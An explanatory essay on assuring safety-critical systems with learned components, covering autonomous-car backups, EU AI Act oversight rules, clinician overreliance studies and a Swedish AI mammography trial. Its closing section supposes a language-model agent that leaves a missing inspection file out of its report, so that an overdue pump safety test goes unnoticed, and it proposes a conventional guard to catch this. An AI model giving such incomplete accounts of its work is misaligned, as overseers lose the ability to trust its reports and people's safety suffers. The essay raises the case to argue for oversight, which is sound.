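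One objection to relying on two learned systems is that they can fail together. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss about one in 100 million. But suppose one in 20 of each system's misses happens in a situation that defeats both. Both will then miss one pedestrian in 200,000, which is 500 times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged her several yards. They doubt that any set of test cases would have included this. Two systems built by separate teams could easily share such a gap, and the number of strange situations seems unlimited.

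Bloomfield and Rushby accept the objection, so they use diversity only to claim that the backup will rarely have to act, not that the car is safe. If the learned layers fail together more often than expected, passengers will suffer more emergency stops, but the backup should still prevent collisions. The argument is good when a simple backup can handle the hazard. No adequate simple backup seems to exist yet for dealing with a car that approaches fast from the side, so safety there still depends on learned perception.

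Their second answer is to divide the operating domain into very narrow domains, which they call micro-ODDs, and give each its own backup. In slow traffic, radar and emergency braking may be enough. On an open motorway, the backup could use longer-range cameras with conventional image processing and respond by slowing down. A separate detector would select the backup.

The detector then becomes critical. The National Academies committee warns that a detector relying on machine learning will sometimes misjudge whether the system is in its operating domain. Bloomfield and Rushby think the task may be simple enough to do without AI. That seems plausible for telling a traffic jam from an open road, since the car's speed and a map are mostly enough. It is less plausible for detecting fog or the kind of freeway closure that Waymo's cars drove into.

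### The case for improving the learned part

Some tasks have no simple guard. A hospital can't easily guard software that checks moles for skin cancer, because a component that could detect a wrong answer would itself have to recognise skin cancer. The hospital can ask a doctor to check the answer, but the doctor may be less accurate than the software or too inclined to agree with it. Even where a guard exists, better learned perception means the guard intervenes abruptly less often.

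The National Academies committee largely supports this approach. It finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their methods discount rare events. It says engineers must redesign these components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. It also wants guards and other safeguards around them, since they will never be perfect.

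To show how far there is to go, the committee compares a 97 per cent success rate on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety engineers often require. An error rate of 3 per cent is 30 million times too high. The comparison is rough, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that large. The 97 per cent comes from a 2019 model and counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Newer models do better, and many ImageNet errors, such as confusing two breeds of dog, would be harmless on the road. A car also sees each object many times as it approaches.

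One proposal is for the learned part to report its uncertainty. Diagnostic software could give a list of possible diagnoses that contains the right one 99 per cent of the time. If the list for a mole is "melanoma or harmless", the doctor takes a sample. But the 99 per cent is an average, and it holds only if future patients resemble those used to set up the method. The guarantee is therefore weakest for unusual patients, for whom the doctor most needs it.

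Software can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the National Academies committee explains that this may fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If colour never mattered in training, the software may not detect a new kind of object that differs from familiar ones only in colour.

A third possibility is mathematical proof. Researchers can prove that small changes to an image won't alter some networks' answers, but they test these methods mainly on small images, and the National Academies committee judges them orders of magnitude behind the perception systems in use. A proof about slight changes to pixels also gives little assurance about how a network will perform in fog.

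Bloomfield and Rushby welcome this research but don't think it can yet justify strong claims about most learned systems. An operator should therefore ask what would happen if the learned part gave the worst possible answer. If a separately checked guard would make that answer harmless, she has good reason to rely on the system. Otherwise she depends on the quality of the learned part, and current evidence can usually support only modest claims about that.

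The committee also wants manufacturers to show that their systems are safe before they are widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. It wants to keep people informed about the risks and benefits of learned safety-critical systems, and says explicitly that it does not advocate broad public trust in them.

### Current rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Another article requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; the Washington Metro controllers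 lacked that authority in 1996.

*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. Those uses include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is August 2028. The oversight duties themselves did not change. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time, because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems.

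Article 14 matches what operators need to believe fairly well, since it covers noticing failures and stopping the system. But it doesn't specify how many failures people must catch, and a stop button is little use to someone who hasn't noticed a failure. It also doesn't apply directly to aircraft, cars or trains, though lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new rules for those industries.

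The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They build on guidance from 2024 for systems that assist people or team up with them. Under that guidance, developers should define the operating domain, show that their data cover it, control the training process and test the result on data they did not use for training. This process, which engineers call learning assurance, is a version of the second approach because it is meant to give grounds for trusting the learned part.

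In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for organisations that run industrial plants, such as power and water companies. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety decisions and advise against letting large language models make them. They prefer designs that send data from the control system to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that system. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

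### Whether explanations help operators

The rules are based on the assumption that people can oversee an AI system if they understand it, and designers often add explanations to help them. An image classifier, for example, may display a heat map of the areas that most affected its answer. People tend to find these reassuring, so researchers need to test whether the explanations also help people notice mistakes.

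In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Working alone, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a good AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with heat maps. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Heat maps did not significantly reduce this drop, even though they often highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

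Training in how AI works may not prevent overtrust either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Half received correct advice from a language model on six cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. The trial was small, and the advice contained far more errors than a good system would make, though the doctors should also have found such frequent errors easier to anticipate.

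Evidence on telling people about a system's limits is weaker. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, a warning about the software's limits had inconsistent effects. All participants saw a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score based on how closely the image matched the training data. Some had first seen examples of confident predictions and others examples of unconfident ones, but this made no significant difference to their trust or its calibration. Because everyone saw the heat maps, the study can't show whether they helped. It also measured the trust that members of the public reported, not doctors' decisions about whether to act.

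Ventura and colleagues point to a more promising method, which is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs least favourably. A hospital that chose software by how much doctors liked it might well reject the safer design.

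Clinicians' own skills may also decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have caused the drop. But if AI caused even part of it, a doctor's record from before AI overstates how well she would cope if the software failed.

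### The Swedish mammography trial

Most of these experiments measure how people respond to advice, but a hospital also needs to know whether its patients do better when clinicians and AI work together. A Swedish trial tested this in ordinary breast screening by randomly assigning about 106,000 women to one of two groups. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

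In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores and one read the rest, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These include cancers that the radiologists missed.

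| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The group with AI did not have more false alarms, and interim results had shown that radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower, but that could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from about 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more.

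The improvement from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent therefore needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been detected later, and finding those early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many there were of each.

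Even so, this is much better evidence than a test of the software alone. If radiologists had stopped looking carefully at mammograms with a low score, the cancers they missed would have counted against the AI group, so the results include any effects of overtrust. The results apply most directly to experienced radiologists who use the same software in similar clinics. The trial did not test letting the software clear low-risk mammograms without any radiologist.

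A radiologist in such a clinic can reasonably believe that this arrangement finds at least roughly as many cancers as two readers do. She has much less reason to believe that the software is right about the mammogram in front of her. Screening in the AI group still did not detect about one cancer in five.

### Language-model agents

Operators and the people who support them also use agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps, such as searching files, running programs and writing reports. An agent's errors may be hard to see because the user often reads only the final report.

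In that report, an agent could omit an obstacle, such as a missing file that blocked part of its work. The user would then have no sign that anything had gone wrong.

Suppose a maintenance manager asks an agent to check 40 inspection records for overdue work. One file is missing, and the agent reports that it found nothing overdue. This is true of the other 39, but the manager will assume it covers all 40. If the missing record belongs to a pump whose safety monitor is overdue for its annual test, nobody will send a technician to test it.

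The agent's makers could instruct it to report every obstacle, but they would still be relying on the learned part to follow the instruction. A guard would be more dependable. It could be a short conventional program that counts the records the agent has opened and blocks the report if there are fewer than 40.
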